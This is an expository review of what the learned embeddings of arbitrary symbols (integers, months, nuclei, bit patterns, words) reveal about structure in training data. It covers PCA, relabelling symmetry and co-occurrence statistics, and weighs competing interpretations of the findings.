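# What the learned embeddings of arbitrary symbols reveal about order and relations in the data

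## Symbols, embedding tables and principal components

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a discrete symbol, such as a word, a whole number, a weekday or a chemical element, inside a neural network. A network cannot do arithmetic on a name, so its designers number the symbols, give each one a vector of random values, and let training adjust those vectors along with the network's other weights. At the start, the vector for "7" is no closer to the vector for "8" than to the vector for "93". Training often changes this. Researchers who project the trained vectors onto a plane find numbers arranged along a line, weekdays on a circle, or place names laid out roughly as on a map, although neither the inputs nor the training answers explicitly gave those arrangements.

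Such pictures appear in small networks trained on toy problems, in networks trained on scientific data and in language models, and researchers disagree about what they are evidence for. Every interpretation of these pictures depends on the table that holds the vectors, the training that adjusts them, and principal component analysis (PCA), the usual method of projecting them.

### The embedding table

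An embedding table for n symbols has n rows and d columns, where each row is a symbol's vector of d numbers. The input "symbol 7" only selects row 7. Papers often write this lookup as multiplication by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position 7 and a 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, so in this encoding 7 is as far from 8 as it is from 93.

The starting values are usually independent random draws. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) draws every entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and controls its spread with a single parameter. A typical width for small experiments is 256. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so all the rows begin about equally far apart.

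During training the network looks up the rows for the symbols in an example, computes a score for each possible answer, and turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the looked-up rows are among those parameters. Yao and colleagues write the motion of the row w for a symbol a as

dw/dt = E[ (∂f/∂w)ᵀ (e − p) ]

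where E is an average over the training examples, f is the list of scores, e is the one-hot vector of the correct answer and p is the list of probabilities that the network gave. The factor e − p is the error. The factor ∂f/∂w measures how the scores respond to a change in the row, and it is zero for every example in which a does not occur. A row therefore moves only on account of the examples that contain its symbol (apart from weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all parameters). Two symbols that occur in similar surroundings with similar answers receive similar pushes, and they tend to end up near each other. With very small starting values, Yao and colleagues show, the early pushes depend mainly on which answers accompany a symbol, with the rest of the context coming in later.

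### What renaming the symbols can change

Suppose someone trains a network twice but renames every symbol in the data for the second run, so that 7 becomes 93, 8 becomes 12, and so on. They also reorder the rows of the starting embedding table to match, moving the row for 7 to position 93. The first example then selects the same vectors in both runs and produces the same outputs, error and gradients, and the gradients update the corresponding rows. After one step the two tables differ only in the order of their rows, and this remains true however long training continues. If the answers are also symbols, the output layer's starting weights must be reordered in the same way.

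The two starting tables were equally probable because their rows are independent draws from the same distribution. Renaming the symbols therefore only permutes the average outcome over random starts. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) gives a step-by-step coupling of this kind for plain fully connected networks, and adds that the property also holds for training in small batches and for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

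Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) give the general definition in *On the non-universality of deep learning*. A learning algorithm is equivariant under a group of transformations if training on transformed data and applying the result to transformed inputs yields the same distribution of outcomes as using the original data and inputs. They stress that equivariance is a property of the training procedure. The trained network may still treat 7 and 93 very differently.

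*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the property for a two-layer network that learns modular addition from one-hot inputs. This version is stronger than the one above because the network has separate weights for the first and second numbers of a sum, so each position can have its own renaming. An embedding table shared by both positions permits only one renaming for both. In either case, the true addition table is exactly as hard for the network to learn as any version scrambled by a permitted renaming.

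Any order in a trained table comes from the data, the targets and the learning procedure, never from the numerals used to name the symbols. An optimiser or a weight penalty can favour certain shapes, such as smooth curves, but it has no access to the names and cannot by itself put 7 beside 8. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) contains the limiting case. If the data distribution and the starting weights (all zeros, for example) are unchanged by any renaming, idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps never separates the symbols. Random starting weights do separate them, but with data this symmetrical, chance determines which symbols end up next to each other.

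Few real tasks are so symmetrical. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) call a renaming of the symbols admissible if it preserves the relation the task depends on. The fewer admissible renamings, the more the data determine. If the relation is "a is less than b", only the renaming that changes nothing is admissible, so every number has a distinct role. If it is "a and b are neighbours in a row", reversing the row is also admissible, so the data don't determine which end is zero. If it is "a and b are neighbours on a ring of six", twelve renamings are admissible (six rotations, each with or without a flip).

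In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), networks that learned to find the maximum or the median of some numbers developed embeddings in numerical order. Networks that learned a shuffled form of addition showed neither that order nor a separation of odd from even. The number symbols carried the same amount of information in both tasks, so the difference had to come from the tasks.

The argument assumes that the rows start out alike. It fails if someone copies them from a network already trained on other data. If a programmer presents the examples in numerical order, the training procedure again depends on the numerals.

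### Inputs that do carry structure

It also doesn't hold when the input code has parts. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) gave their network numbers in binary, with one learned vector per bit position. A number's embedding is the sum of the vectors for its 1 bits, so 1001 becomes v0 + v3. Eight vectors are therefore enough to embed all 256 eight-bit numbers. Numbers that share bits are close together before any training. Switching on a given bit always shifts the embedding by the same vector, so a projection of the table will show parallel lines and parallelograms even at the first training step.

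Yan and colleagues projected the trained embeddings and found several lines for addition and multiplication, and small clusters joined by a Z-shaped path for sorting. They interpret these patterns as a number system that the network learned. The differences between tasks support this interpretation, since training sets the length and direction of each bit vector, but the parallelism was already built into the code.

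After training on only 64 of the 256 numbers, the network still reached 96.53% accuracy on addition. In a run that held out 65% of the numbers, the unseen ones appeared at their proper places in the projection. A one-hot table cannot do this, because the row for a number that never occurs in training is never updated and keeps its random initial values.

Writing numbers as separate digits is an intermediate case. A network that receives 73 as "7" followed by "3" gets the same first symbol for every number from 70 to 79, so the input already groups numbers by tens, but the ten digits are still arbitrary symbols.

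Bit structure can also appear in a table that has one free row per symbol. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) describes networks trained to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators. In one network, the leading directions of the embedding table group the eight-bit tokens by binary pattern, treating rotations of a pattern as the same. Another direction varies with the number of 1s at even positions minus the number at odd positions. The network learned this bit structure from the sequences it was trained to predict.

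### Principal components

Embeddings with 256 dimensions can't be plotted directly, and plotting only two columns of the table would be pointless. According to *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019), a single coordinate has no fixed interpretation, and two runs of the same experiment may give completely different embedding spaces because of random initialization. PCA replaces the coordinates with directions that depend on the points themselves.

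Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define it as follows. Subtract from each column of the table its mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. Find the direction along which the points vary most; then, among the directions perpendicular to it, the one along which they vary most, and so on. The singular value decomposition delivers all of these at once. It writes the centred table as

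X = U S Wᵀ

where the columns of U and of W are perpendicular unit vectors and S is diagonal, with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns of W are the directions. The coordinates of the symbols on component k are the k-th column of U times sₖ. The variance along that component is sₖ²/(n − 1), and its share of the total, the explained variance, is sₖ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Of all flat projections, the one onto the first two components leaves the smallest squared error.

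The same picture can also be computed from the Gram matrix XXᵀ, which has n rows and n columns and holds the inner product of every pair of centred embeddings. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, shows that XXᵀ and the d-by-d matrix XᵀX have the same nonzero eigenvalues, the squared singular values, and that the eigenvectors of XXᵀ are the columns of U. The projection therefore depends only on inner products between symbols, so rotating the whole table changes its entries but not the picture. This also makes it possible to pool networks of different widths. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* averages matrices of cosine similarities, which are inner products of vectors scaled to length one, over all networks that had learned a task with more than 90% accuracy, and applies PCA to the average.

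PCA doesn't use the names either. Renaming the symbols changes which label each dot has but not where the dots are, and the researcher is the one who reads an order from the labels.

The share of variance that a two-dimensional plot leaves out varies widely. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, two components carry 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so the plot shows nearly all of it. In the pseudorandom-number network, the first four components carry 5.1%, 4.0%, 3.2% and 2.4%, so even the best plane omits more than nine tenths of the variance. Yet the third component is the one that can be clearly interpreted, in terms of even and odd bit positions.

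The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, so a number line may run left to right in one plot and right to left in the next. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two corresponding axes within their plane is also equally valid. For circles, this matters more than the choice of sign.

Six symbols on a regular hexagon show this in full. Put them at distance 1 from the origin, at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. The points are

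(1, 0), (½, √3/2), (−½, √3/2), (−1, 0), (−½, −√3/2), (½, −√3/2)

and both columns already have mean zero. The squares in the first column add up to 1 + ¼ + ¼ + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3. Those in the second add up to 4 × ¾ = 3. The products of the two columns cancel, so XᵀX is 3 times the identity matrix. It has two eigenvalues of 3, and each component carries half the variance. The Gram matrix gives the same result from the other side: its entries are the cosines of the angles between symbols (1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ along the first row), and its eigenvalues are 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0.

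Every direction in the plane is now as good a "first component" as any other. If the symbols are numbered 0 to 5 around the hexagon, the correlation between those numbers and the symbols' coordinates on the first component can be anything from −0.83 to 0.83, depending on how the axes are turned. The hexagon stays the same, and neither axis means anything alone. In a trained table, the two eigenvalues will differ slightly, say 3.01 and 3.00, so the software will report definite axes, but their directions depend on noise and would differ in another training run. Six symbols evenly spaced on a straight line, by contrast, have only one nonzero eigenvalue, and their coordinates on that component give their order, up to sign.

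### Three senses of "unspecified"

Researchers often remark that nobody specified the structure that a projection shows, by which they may mean that the structure is absent from the input code. The relabelling argument guarantees this for index inputs with random initialization, but not for binary inputs.

It can also mean that no target encodes the structure. If a network has to output the quantity 7.0 for the symbol "7", its targets contain the number line, even if its inputs are arbitrary. By contrast, the toy model in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) adds the embeddings of two number symbols and has to produce a target vector for their sum. In one version, each target is a fixed random vector, so the target for 14 is no nearer to the target for 15 than to the target for 3. The only information about order in the data is which pairs of symbols have the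 same target.

Or the remark can mean that no single training example is enough to infer the structure. In that model, learning that 6 and 8 go with a certain random vector doesn't show where 6 lies. But if a second example pairs 5 and 9 with the same vector, and the rest of the network maps different sums of embeddings to different outputs, then the embeddings of 6 and 8 must have the same sum as those of 5 and 9. With enough such constraints, the embeddings must be evenly spaced points on a line. Liu and colleagues calculate that for ten numbers, the training set is usually sufficient once it contains around 40% of all possible sums.

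A structure can be specified in one of these senses but not in another. In a task of comparing two index symbols, the target for "3, 5" gives the order of those two numbers, but no single example gives the order of a hundred numbers. Determining that order requires at least the 99 comparisons between neighbours. The dataset as a whole can still fully determine a structure that is unspecified in all three senses, as it does with the evenly spaced line in the sums with random targets.

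There are four competing views on what the projection is evidence for. One is that the network has recovered facts about the domain, such as the order of the numbers or the positions of the cities, from examples that each contained only a small part of that information. Another is that the geometry follows from statistics of the data, above all which symbols occur together, and that there is no need to explain it by what the network has understood. A more sceptical view is that principal component analysis can itself produce the pattern, because vectors that change smoothly along a sequence have principal components that oscillate like waves. Finally, some researchers hold that a circle in the projection is evidence only once someone has shown how the network uses it to compute its answers, as has been done for modular addition.

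## The view that the network has recovered facts about the domain

People who take a projection as evidence of recovered facts usually argue that the layout matches something true of the domain and that the network can use it to answer questions that were not in its training data. The second point is harder to dismiss, and the oldest examples show it clearly.

### Integers as vectors, operations as matrices

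Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, began with the "number problem". Its symbols are the integers 0 to 9 and nine operations, from −4 to +4, all modulo 10, so counting wraps round from 9 to 0. The data are 90 triplets such as (4, +3, 7) and (9, +3, 2). The method receives both numbers and operations as arbitrary symbols, and learns a two-dimensional vector for each number and a two-by-two matrix for each operation. It answers by multiplying the matrix by the vector, so the matrix for +3 times the vector for 4 should be close to the vector for 7.

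A person could build a solution by hand by placing the ten numbers on a circle, 36° apart, and treating +3 as a rotation by 108°. The number 4 is at 144°, and the rotation takes it to 252°, the position of 7.

To find a solution by training, one needs a suitable loss. Simply minimising the squared distance between the product Ra and the correct vector b doesn't work, because everything can shrink to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead treat Ra as a noisy copy of one of the number vectors and maximise the probability that it is a copy of the right one:

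p(b | a, R) = exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

The sum runs over all the number vectors v, so training pulls Ra towards the right answer and away from the wrong ones. After 125 iterations on 70 randomly chosen triplets, the ten vectors lay almost evenly spaced on a circle, and every matrix was close to a rotation combined with a stretch. The method completed all 90 triplets correctly, including the 20 not used in training.

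The learned circle isn't the one a person would draw, though. These are the rotation angles:

| Operation | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built circle | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° |
| Learned circle | −108.02° | 144.02° | 35.98° | −71.97° |

The operation +3 has the smallest rotation, so the numbers run round the circle as 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. This order is not a defect, because the data don't favour steps of 1 over steps of 3. Multiplying every number and operation by 3, modulo 10, turns each true triple into another true triple. For example, (4, +3, 7) becomes (2, −1, 1). The method recovered arithmetic modulo 10, and the matrix for +1 encodes the counting order, although consecutive numbers aren't neighbours on the circle.

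The symbols were arbitrary to the method. Sutskever and Hinton, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, point out that the learned matrix for +3 has nothing in common with the learned vector for 3.

When the method learns ordinary addition on the numbers 1 to 50, the vectors form a spiral with the small numbers at the centre. After training on 330 of the 430 valid triplets, the method completed all 430. Sums above 50 have no correct answer in the data, yet the products for 49 + 3, 48 + 4 and 50 + 2 are at almost the same point, on the natural continuation of the spiral.

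The best single piece of evidence for this view comes from another experiment.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained on the numbers 1 to 15 but removed every triplet that contained 10. The spiral came out with a gap between 9 and 11, so the layout had fixed where 10 belonged before any example included it. They then added one triplet, (10, +1, 11), and let only the vector for 10 change. After two iterations the vector had moved into the gap, and the method completed every triplet containing 10 correctly.

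This result comes partly from the designers' choices, as well as from the data. They chose two dimensions and matrix multiplication, which allow a very compact solution to modular addition. Sutskever and Hinton explain that with many dimensions the method can represent almost any set of relations, true or false, and generalises badly, whereas few dimensions force it to exploit regularities. Their harder version used addition and multiplication modulo 12, with a four-by-four matrix for every number and operation. The method made no errors in five runs when they held out 30 of the 288 facts, but averaged 24 errors when they held out 90.

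Paccanaro and Hinton also tried completing triplets with PCA applied directly to the one-hot coded data. This worked very well on ordinary addition but poorly on modular addition. So simple correlations between symbols are enough to do well on ordinary addition.

### Family trees and German states

The idea goes back to the 1980s. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) noted that earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation had depended on the experimenter picking similar patterns for similar concepts. He wanted the network to choose the patterns. His data described two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triplets such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer). Each person was input as a one-hot vector, which the network had to encode in six units.

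Hinton could read the result from the weights without any projection. One of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network usually completed the four triplets he had held out, but it had trouble when more were missing.

Linear relational embedding, the vector-and-matrix method from the number problem, did better on the family-tree problem. With three dimensions, it completed 12 held-out triplets without error. In one test, Paccanaro and Hinton removed both facts about who Colin's aunts are, and the method still produced the correct answers, Jennifer and Margaret. It had to learn the meaning of "aunt" from other people's aunts and Colin's place in the tree from his other relatives.

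In most of the mistakes on family trees in Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, the method treated "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. These errors show that the method had recovered most of the rule but missed an exception.

Words like "nationality" need care because the triplets contain no countries, only two sets of people with no relations linking one set to the other. The label "English versus Italian" comes from whoever looks at the weights. To avoid awkward questions about whether a network understands what "old" means, Hinton proposed in 1986 listing the people for whom a unit is active and judging the unit by whether dividing people this way helps to express the regularities of the domain.

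Thirty years later, *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (Guo and Berkhahn, 2016) described the same kind of table, learned by a network that forecast sales. Guo and Berkhahn trained the network on about a million daily records from 1,115 stores of the German chain Rossmann. It predicted a store's sales for the day from the store, its state, the date, and whether a promotion was running. Each of the 12 states got a vector of six numbers. The data included no coordinates or borders. A contestant in the forecasting competition had inferred each store's state by matching its closing days with regional holiday calendars.

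Guo and Berkhahn plotted the state vectors with t-SNE, and the layout resembled the map of Germany. t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours close but does not preserve larger distances. Their explanation for the resemblance is that states with similar patterns in the data get similar vectors, and neighbouring states tend to be alike. They also define a distance between two stores as the average change in predicted sales when one store replaces the other and everything else stays fixed. Over 10,000 random pairs of stores, distances in the embedding grew roughly in line with this measure.

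So the network recovered which states are commercially alike, and the embedding resembles the map because commerce follows geography. If two distant states had had the same sales patterns, they would have ended up side by side. The resemblance is also judged by eye, from twelve dots that the viewer may rotate and flip at will.

### Integers learned from sequences

Integer sequences give a network more facts to recover than a short list of operations does. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the rule behind a sequence. Given 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, the network should write that each term is the previous term plus the previous term's position. The training sequences came from randomly generated formulas. The network received integers in base 10,000, so each number below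 10,000 was a single symbol.

A t-SNE plot of the embeddings of the first 100 integers shows them in clear numerical order. The cosine similarities between embeddings show the expected bright band for numbers close to each other, but also diagonal lines for numbers with common divisors, clearest at multiples of 6 and 12. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the network "naturally learns a base-6 representation".

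That reading credits the network with more than the evidence requires. Two numbers that differ by 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 2 and when divided by 3, so a table that tracked only those two remainders would show lines at multiples of 6 without anything like a base-6 numeral. The formulas in the training data used remainders and integer division with small constants, so tracking small divisors would help the network.

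Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, tested for such properties directly. They learned embeddings from about 300,000 sequences in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), fitted a linear classifier to the vectors of the numbers 1 to 1,000, and tested it on 1,001 to 2,000. The classifier can succeed on the second range only if the same direction in the embedding space marks the property in both.

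| Property | Accuracy of the baseline | Vectors from web text (GloVe) | Vectors from OEIS (FastText, whole numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Divisible by 4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Prime | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The last column matters most here because this version of FastText treats each number as a single symbol. Another version also uses strings of digits within each number, and a number's last digits determine whether it is divisible by 4.

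The FastText vectors, trained on Wikipedia and other text, captured the size of numbers better than the OEIS vectors. Their best coordinate accounted for 90% of the variation in the numbers' values, compared with 49% for the best OEIS coordinate. Ryskina and Knight fitted and scored these regressions on the same numbers, so the figures somewhat overstate the fit. The vectors reflect their sources, roughly as the view predicts. Writers of ordinary text use numbers mostly for amounts and dates, while OEIS contributors care about divisibility.

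The result for primes is less impressive than it looks. OEIS contains the list of primes and many sequences derived from it, so primes often appear next to other primes. The network learned which numbers mathematicians list together, rather than working out primality from arithmetic. A number's neighbours in a list are less help on analogy questions from aptitude tests. On 79 such questions, the same family of vectors scored 0.34, against 0.28 for guessing, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few questions.

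### Protons and neutrons

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for this view and extends the argument to measured data from physics. The dataset covers 3,363 atomic nuclei, with the number of protons, Z, ranging from 1 to 118 and the number of neutrons, N, from 0 to 178. The network receives one symbol for Z, one for N and one for the quantity to predict. It outputs a number and is trained with a squared-error loss.

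The network predicts up to ten targets. Eight are physical: the binding energy (the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate protons and neutrons), the charge radius, and six energies connected with removing particles or with radioactive decay. The other two are Z and N themselves, which Kitouni and colleagues often added to regularise training.

Physicists have had a good approximate theory of binding energy since the 1930s. The semi-empirical mass formula treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = N + Z, it reads

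E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

The volume term adds binding energy for every particle. The surface term subtracts some of it, since particles at the edge have fewer neighbours. The Coulomb term accounts for the repulsion between protons, and the asymmetry term for the loss of binding when the numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N) are unequal. The pairing term δ raises the binding energy when Z and N are both even and lowers it when both are odd.

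#### The helix

The trained embeddings of N and of Z form a helix in their first three principal components, with the numbers in order along its axis. Kitouni and colleagues also trained a network on energies computed from the formula instead of measured ones, and its embeddings formed a similar but cleaner helix.

They explain the helix by how binding energy varies. Binding energy grows almost in proportion to the mass number A, and position along the helix's axis accounts for that growth. For a fixed number of neutrons, the binding energy per particle peaks at one number of protons and falls off smoothly on both sides. Each number of neutrons therefore needs its own unbroken stretch of proton numbers with a peak within it. A helix, as a stack of circles, can fit all these stretches on one continuous curve.

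To check whether the network uses the shape, they fitted a helix to the projected embeddings,

r(t) = R[cos(2πft + φ)u + sin(2πft + φ)v] + P t a + r₀

where a is the direction of the axis, u and v are perpendicular to it, P sets the length, R the radius and f the number of turns. Then they changed one parameter at a time and looked at the predictions. The clearest results come from the network trained on the formula, for N between 40 and 120 and Z between 25 and 80.

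Stretching the helix by 20% raises the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount, and compressing it lowers the prediction, as a change in the volume term would. Plotted against N or Z, the predictions form a downward-facing arc. Widening the helix by 50% sharpens the arc, and narrowing the helix flattens it. Kitouni and colleagues think the radius probably sets the strength of the asymmetry term. Doubling the number of turns produces two arcs instead of one. This matches no term of the formula, but it shows that one turn of the helix makes one arc.

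These interventions show that the helix is much more than a visual pattern, but they don't provide a complete account. The paper's conclusion refers to "a full description of the algorithms", while its appendix on the helix states that "the full picture is not completely clear yet".

The helix also depends on weight decay during training. Without it, the network predicted about as well and its embeddings still formed a continuous curve, but not a helix. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that weight decay favours curves that wrap around the origin. If so, the winding is partly a product of the optimiser, although the continuity reflects the physics.

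#### Order and parity

The projection also separates even numbers from odd ones. Kitouni and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the average distance between numbers of opposite parity by the average distance between numbers of the same parity. They measured order by counting how often consecutive numbers appear in the right sequence along the first component. They trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the nuclei. All the networks fitted their training data closely, but those with more order and a wider even-odd split made smaller errors on nuclei left out of training.

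One would expect this pattern if the structure makes generalisation possible. However, the networks compared had different amounts of training data, which weakens the evidence. More data could improve both the layout and the predictions without either causing the other.

Order in the embeddings is unsurprising when Z and N are among the targets, but Kitouni and colleagues report in a footnote that it persists without them. When they trained on one target at a time, the helix appeared only with binding energy, and the even-odd split was strongest with the separation energies, which depend on pairing. Z and N as targets produced nothing particularly interesting. The structure therefore came mainly from physical quantities, although binding energy rises with A and so carries a good deal of order itself.

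#### Matches with theory

The network computes its output by adding up the activity of its last hidden layer with fixed weights. Kitouni and colleagues then computed the principal components of that activity over all nuclei and compared each with the terms of known theories. One component resembles the volume term and another the pairing term. A third has a staircase pattern that nothing in the mass formula predicts, but which resembles the correction from the nuclear shell model, a later theory in which nuclei are unusually stable at the "magic numbers" 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126.

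The shell-model match is the most striking of these, since the formula that explains the rest has no such term. However, the matching method is loose, because with many components and many candidate terms, some pair will always be the most similar. Kitouni and colleagues describe it as a simple heuristic that gives visually compelling matches. They also argue against the objection that PCA produces waves by itself.

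### Bit patterns from a random number generator

Nobody can check a nuclear embedding against the full truth, because nuclear theory is incomplete, but an embedding learned from a computer program's output can be checked against the program. The generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* keep a hidden 16-bit state, scramble it, and output eight bits after rotating them by an amount that depends on the top bits of the state. Rotating 00001111 by one place gives 00011110 to the left or 10000111 to the right. The network receives only the outputs, as 256 arbitrary symbols.

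On the first two principal components, these symbols form 18 clusters. The first component follows the number of 0 bits, and the second follows the number of separate runs of 0s, counted as if the eight bits formed a ring. For example, 126 (01111110) has a single run because its two ends join, and it shares a cluster with 63 (00111111). Rotating the bits changes neither count. Numerical order hardly matters. The consecutive numbers 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000) lie far apart because the first has one 0 and the second has seven.

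The clusters are coarser than the symmetry. For example, the strings 00010111 and 00110011 have the same two counts and fall into the same cluster, but neither is a rotation of the other.

Two comparisons suggest that the layout reflects this generator in particular. The same grouping appears in networks trained on larger versions of the generator. A network trained on a mixture of generators, some of which don't rotate their output, develops a different grouping. If networks trained on eight-bit numbers generally formed these clusters, the mixture should have produced them too.

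### Patterns that people already knew

Researchers recognised each of these patterns by comparing it with something they already knew: modular arithmetic, a family tree, a map, a mass formula, or the source code of a data generator. A sceptic can say that an embedding table with hundreds of dimensions has many possible projections, and that researchers publish those that look familiar.

This objection fails for some of the evidence. The network got the 20 unseen triplets in the number problem right whether or not anyone looked at the circle, and the vector for 10 went into a gap that already existed. The changes in predictions when Kitouni and colleagues stretched the helix don't depend on anyone recognizing a shape either. The objection is stronger against the map of Germany and the matched nuclear components, where the resemblance itself is the evidence.

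A harder problem is whether anyone could interpret a layout without already knowing what structure to look for. The learned circle of ten numbers, with 3 next to 0, would look scrambled to someone who expected counting order and did not know modular arithmetic. In the random number generator, the fifth and sixth components have no clear interpretation, even though every step of the program is public. They may encode something real that nobody has thought to look for, or they may encode nothing that has a simple description.

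Kitouni and colleagues applied symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to the features of their network's last hidden layer and built a new expression for binding energy from two of them. Its typical error is about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the semi-empirical mass formula on the same data. Searching for a formula directly in the data gave worse results. But the new expression contains the sine of a weighted combination of N and Z, for which they offer no physical meaning, and they concede that it is less interpretable than the semi-empirical formula.

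There is good evidence that embeddings can hold regularities of a domain in a form that gives correct answers to new questions. It is much less clear that people can discover unknown facts by looking at the embeddings. None of these studies contains a convincing demonstration, in which someone first reads a fact off a projection and then confirms it by measurement.

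## The view that the geometry follows from statistics of the data

In Ryskina and Knight's experiment, prime numbers ended up with similar vectors because mathematicians list primes together. Some researchers think most of these layouts arise this way. They hold that the geometry of an embedding table follows from how often symbols occur near each other in the training data, and that one can calculate it from those frequencies without looking inside a network.

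The theory is most developed for the case where the symbols are words, such as "April" or "1776", and the training signal is which words appear near each other.

### The co-occurrence matrix

Let P_i be the frequency of word i in a body of text, and P_ij the frequency with which i and j appear within a few words of each other. If words were scattered independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the relative departure from this:

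M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 1 for two words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance, 0 for words that occur together exactly as often as expected, and −2 for words that never occur together. For most pairs, the entry is close to the pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), which is log 3 ≈ 1.10 in the first case. But the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together.

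Word2vec (2013) learns word vectors by aligning the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing random pairs apart. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors would equal the pointwise mutual information between the words. In practice, the vectors have a few hundred dimensions and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so the inner products can only approximate these values, and the 2014 result doesn't determine which approximation training finds.

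Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a close relative of word2vec. They replace its loss with a polynomial approximation and weight the word pairs so that very common words don't dominate. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

‖W Wᵀ − M‖²

where W is the embedding table and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training therefore brings the Gram matrix of the embeddings as close to M as d dimensions allow. The best solution uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Up to a rotation, the coordinate of word i on axis k is

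√λ_k · v_k(i)

where v_k is the k-th eigenvector and λ_k its eigenvalue. Anyone who can count word pairs can compute these axes. From a small random start, training learns them one at a time, and an axis with a large eigenvalue appears sooner than one with a small eigenvalue.

Trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, this simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies correctly, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Computing the vectors directly from M, with no training, gave 66.3%. The result depends heavily on the choice of matrix, since the same computation on pointwise mutual information gave only 8.4%.

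### Why the months form a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) add the assumption about the text that the entry of M for two months depends only on how far apart the months are, so January and February have the same entry as June and July. They call this translation symmetry and write M_ij = C(distance between i and j). With enough dimensions, the inner products of the month vectors equal the month-by-month block of M, so one can study that block alone.

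Each row of the block is the row above it shifted by one place. Number the months from 0 to 11, take a wave v(m) = cos(2πkm/12) that goes through k cycles in a year, and multiply it by the block. Entry m of the result is

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] · cos(2πkm/12)

where both sums run over the twelve possible shifts d. The step uses the formula for the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because C is the same for a shift of d forwards and a shift of d backwards. The wave has come back multiplied by the number in square brackets, so it is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue.

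A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. Each frequency from 1 to 5 therefore gives two components of equal variance, and plotting one against the other places the months around a circle. For k = 1, neighbouring months are 30° apart. All of this follows from the symmetry alone. The function C sets the size of each circle, and if C falls smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest circle.

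In Wikipedia, the entries fall off roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues give the yearly cycle a length of 2 and let C add up the contributions from every lap, since "January" near "April" may mean this January, the next one or the last:

C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2n|/σ), summed over all whole numbers n

The width σ sets how quickly the association fades. In the limit of many symbols, the variance of each component of circle n is proportional to 2σ/(1 + π²n²σ²). With σ = 1, which is half a cycle, the shares of the variance are as follows.

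| Circle | 1/(1 + π²n²) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.0920 | 59% |
| n = 2 | 0.0247 | 16% |
| n = 3 | 0.0111 | 7% |
| All circles | 0.1565 | 100% |

A plot of the first two components would show a perfect circle and leave out 41% of the variance. The third component goes up and down twice per cycle, which bends the circle into a saddle in a three-dimensional plot. With twelve symbols, the exact formula gives 61% and 17% of the variance for the first two circles. With many symbols and a width of 0.1, the first circle accounts for only 20%, although the statistics are just as symmetrical.

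### Why historical years form a rippled curve

Years don't wrap round, so the argument about shifted rows fails at the ends, where a year has neighbours on one side only. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential function C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/σ), with the years spread evenly from −1 to 1. The function satisfies

(1 − σ² d²/dx²) exp(−|x|/σ) = 2σ δ(x)

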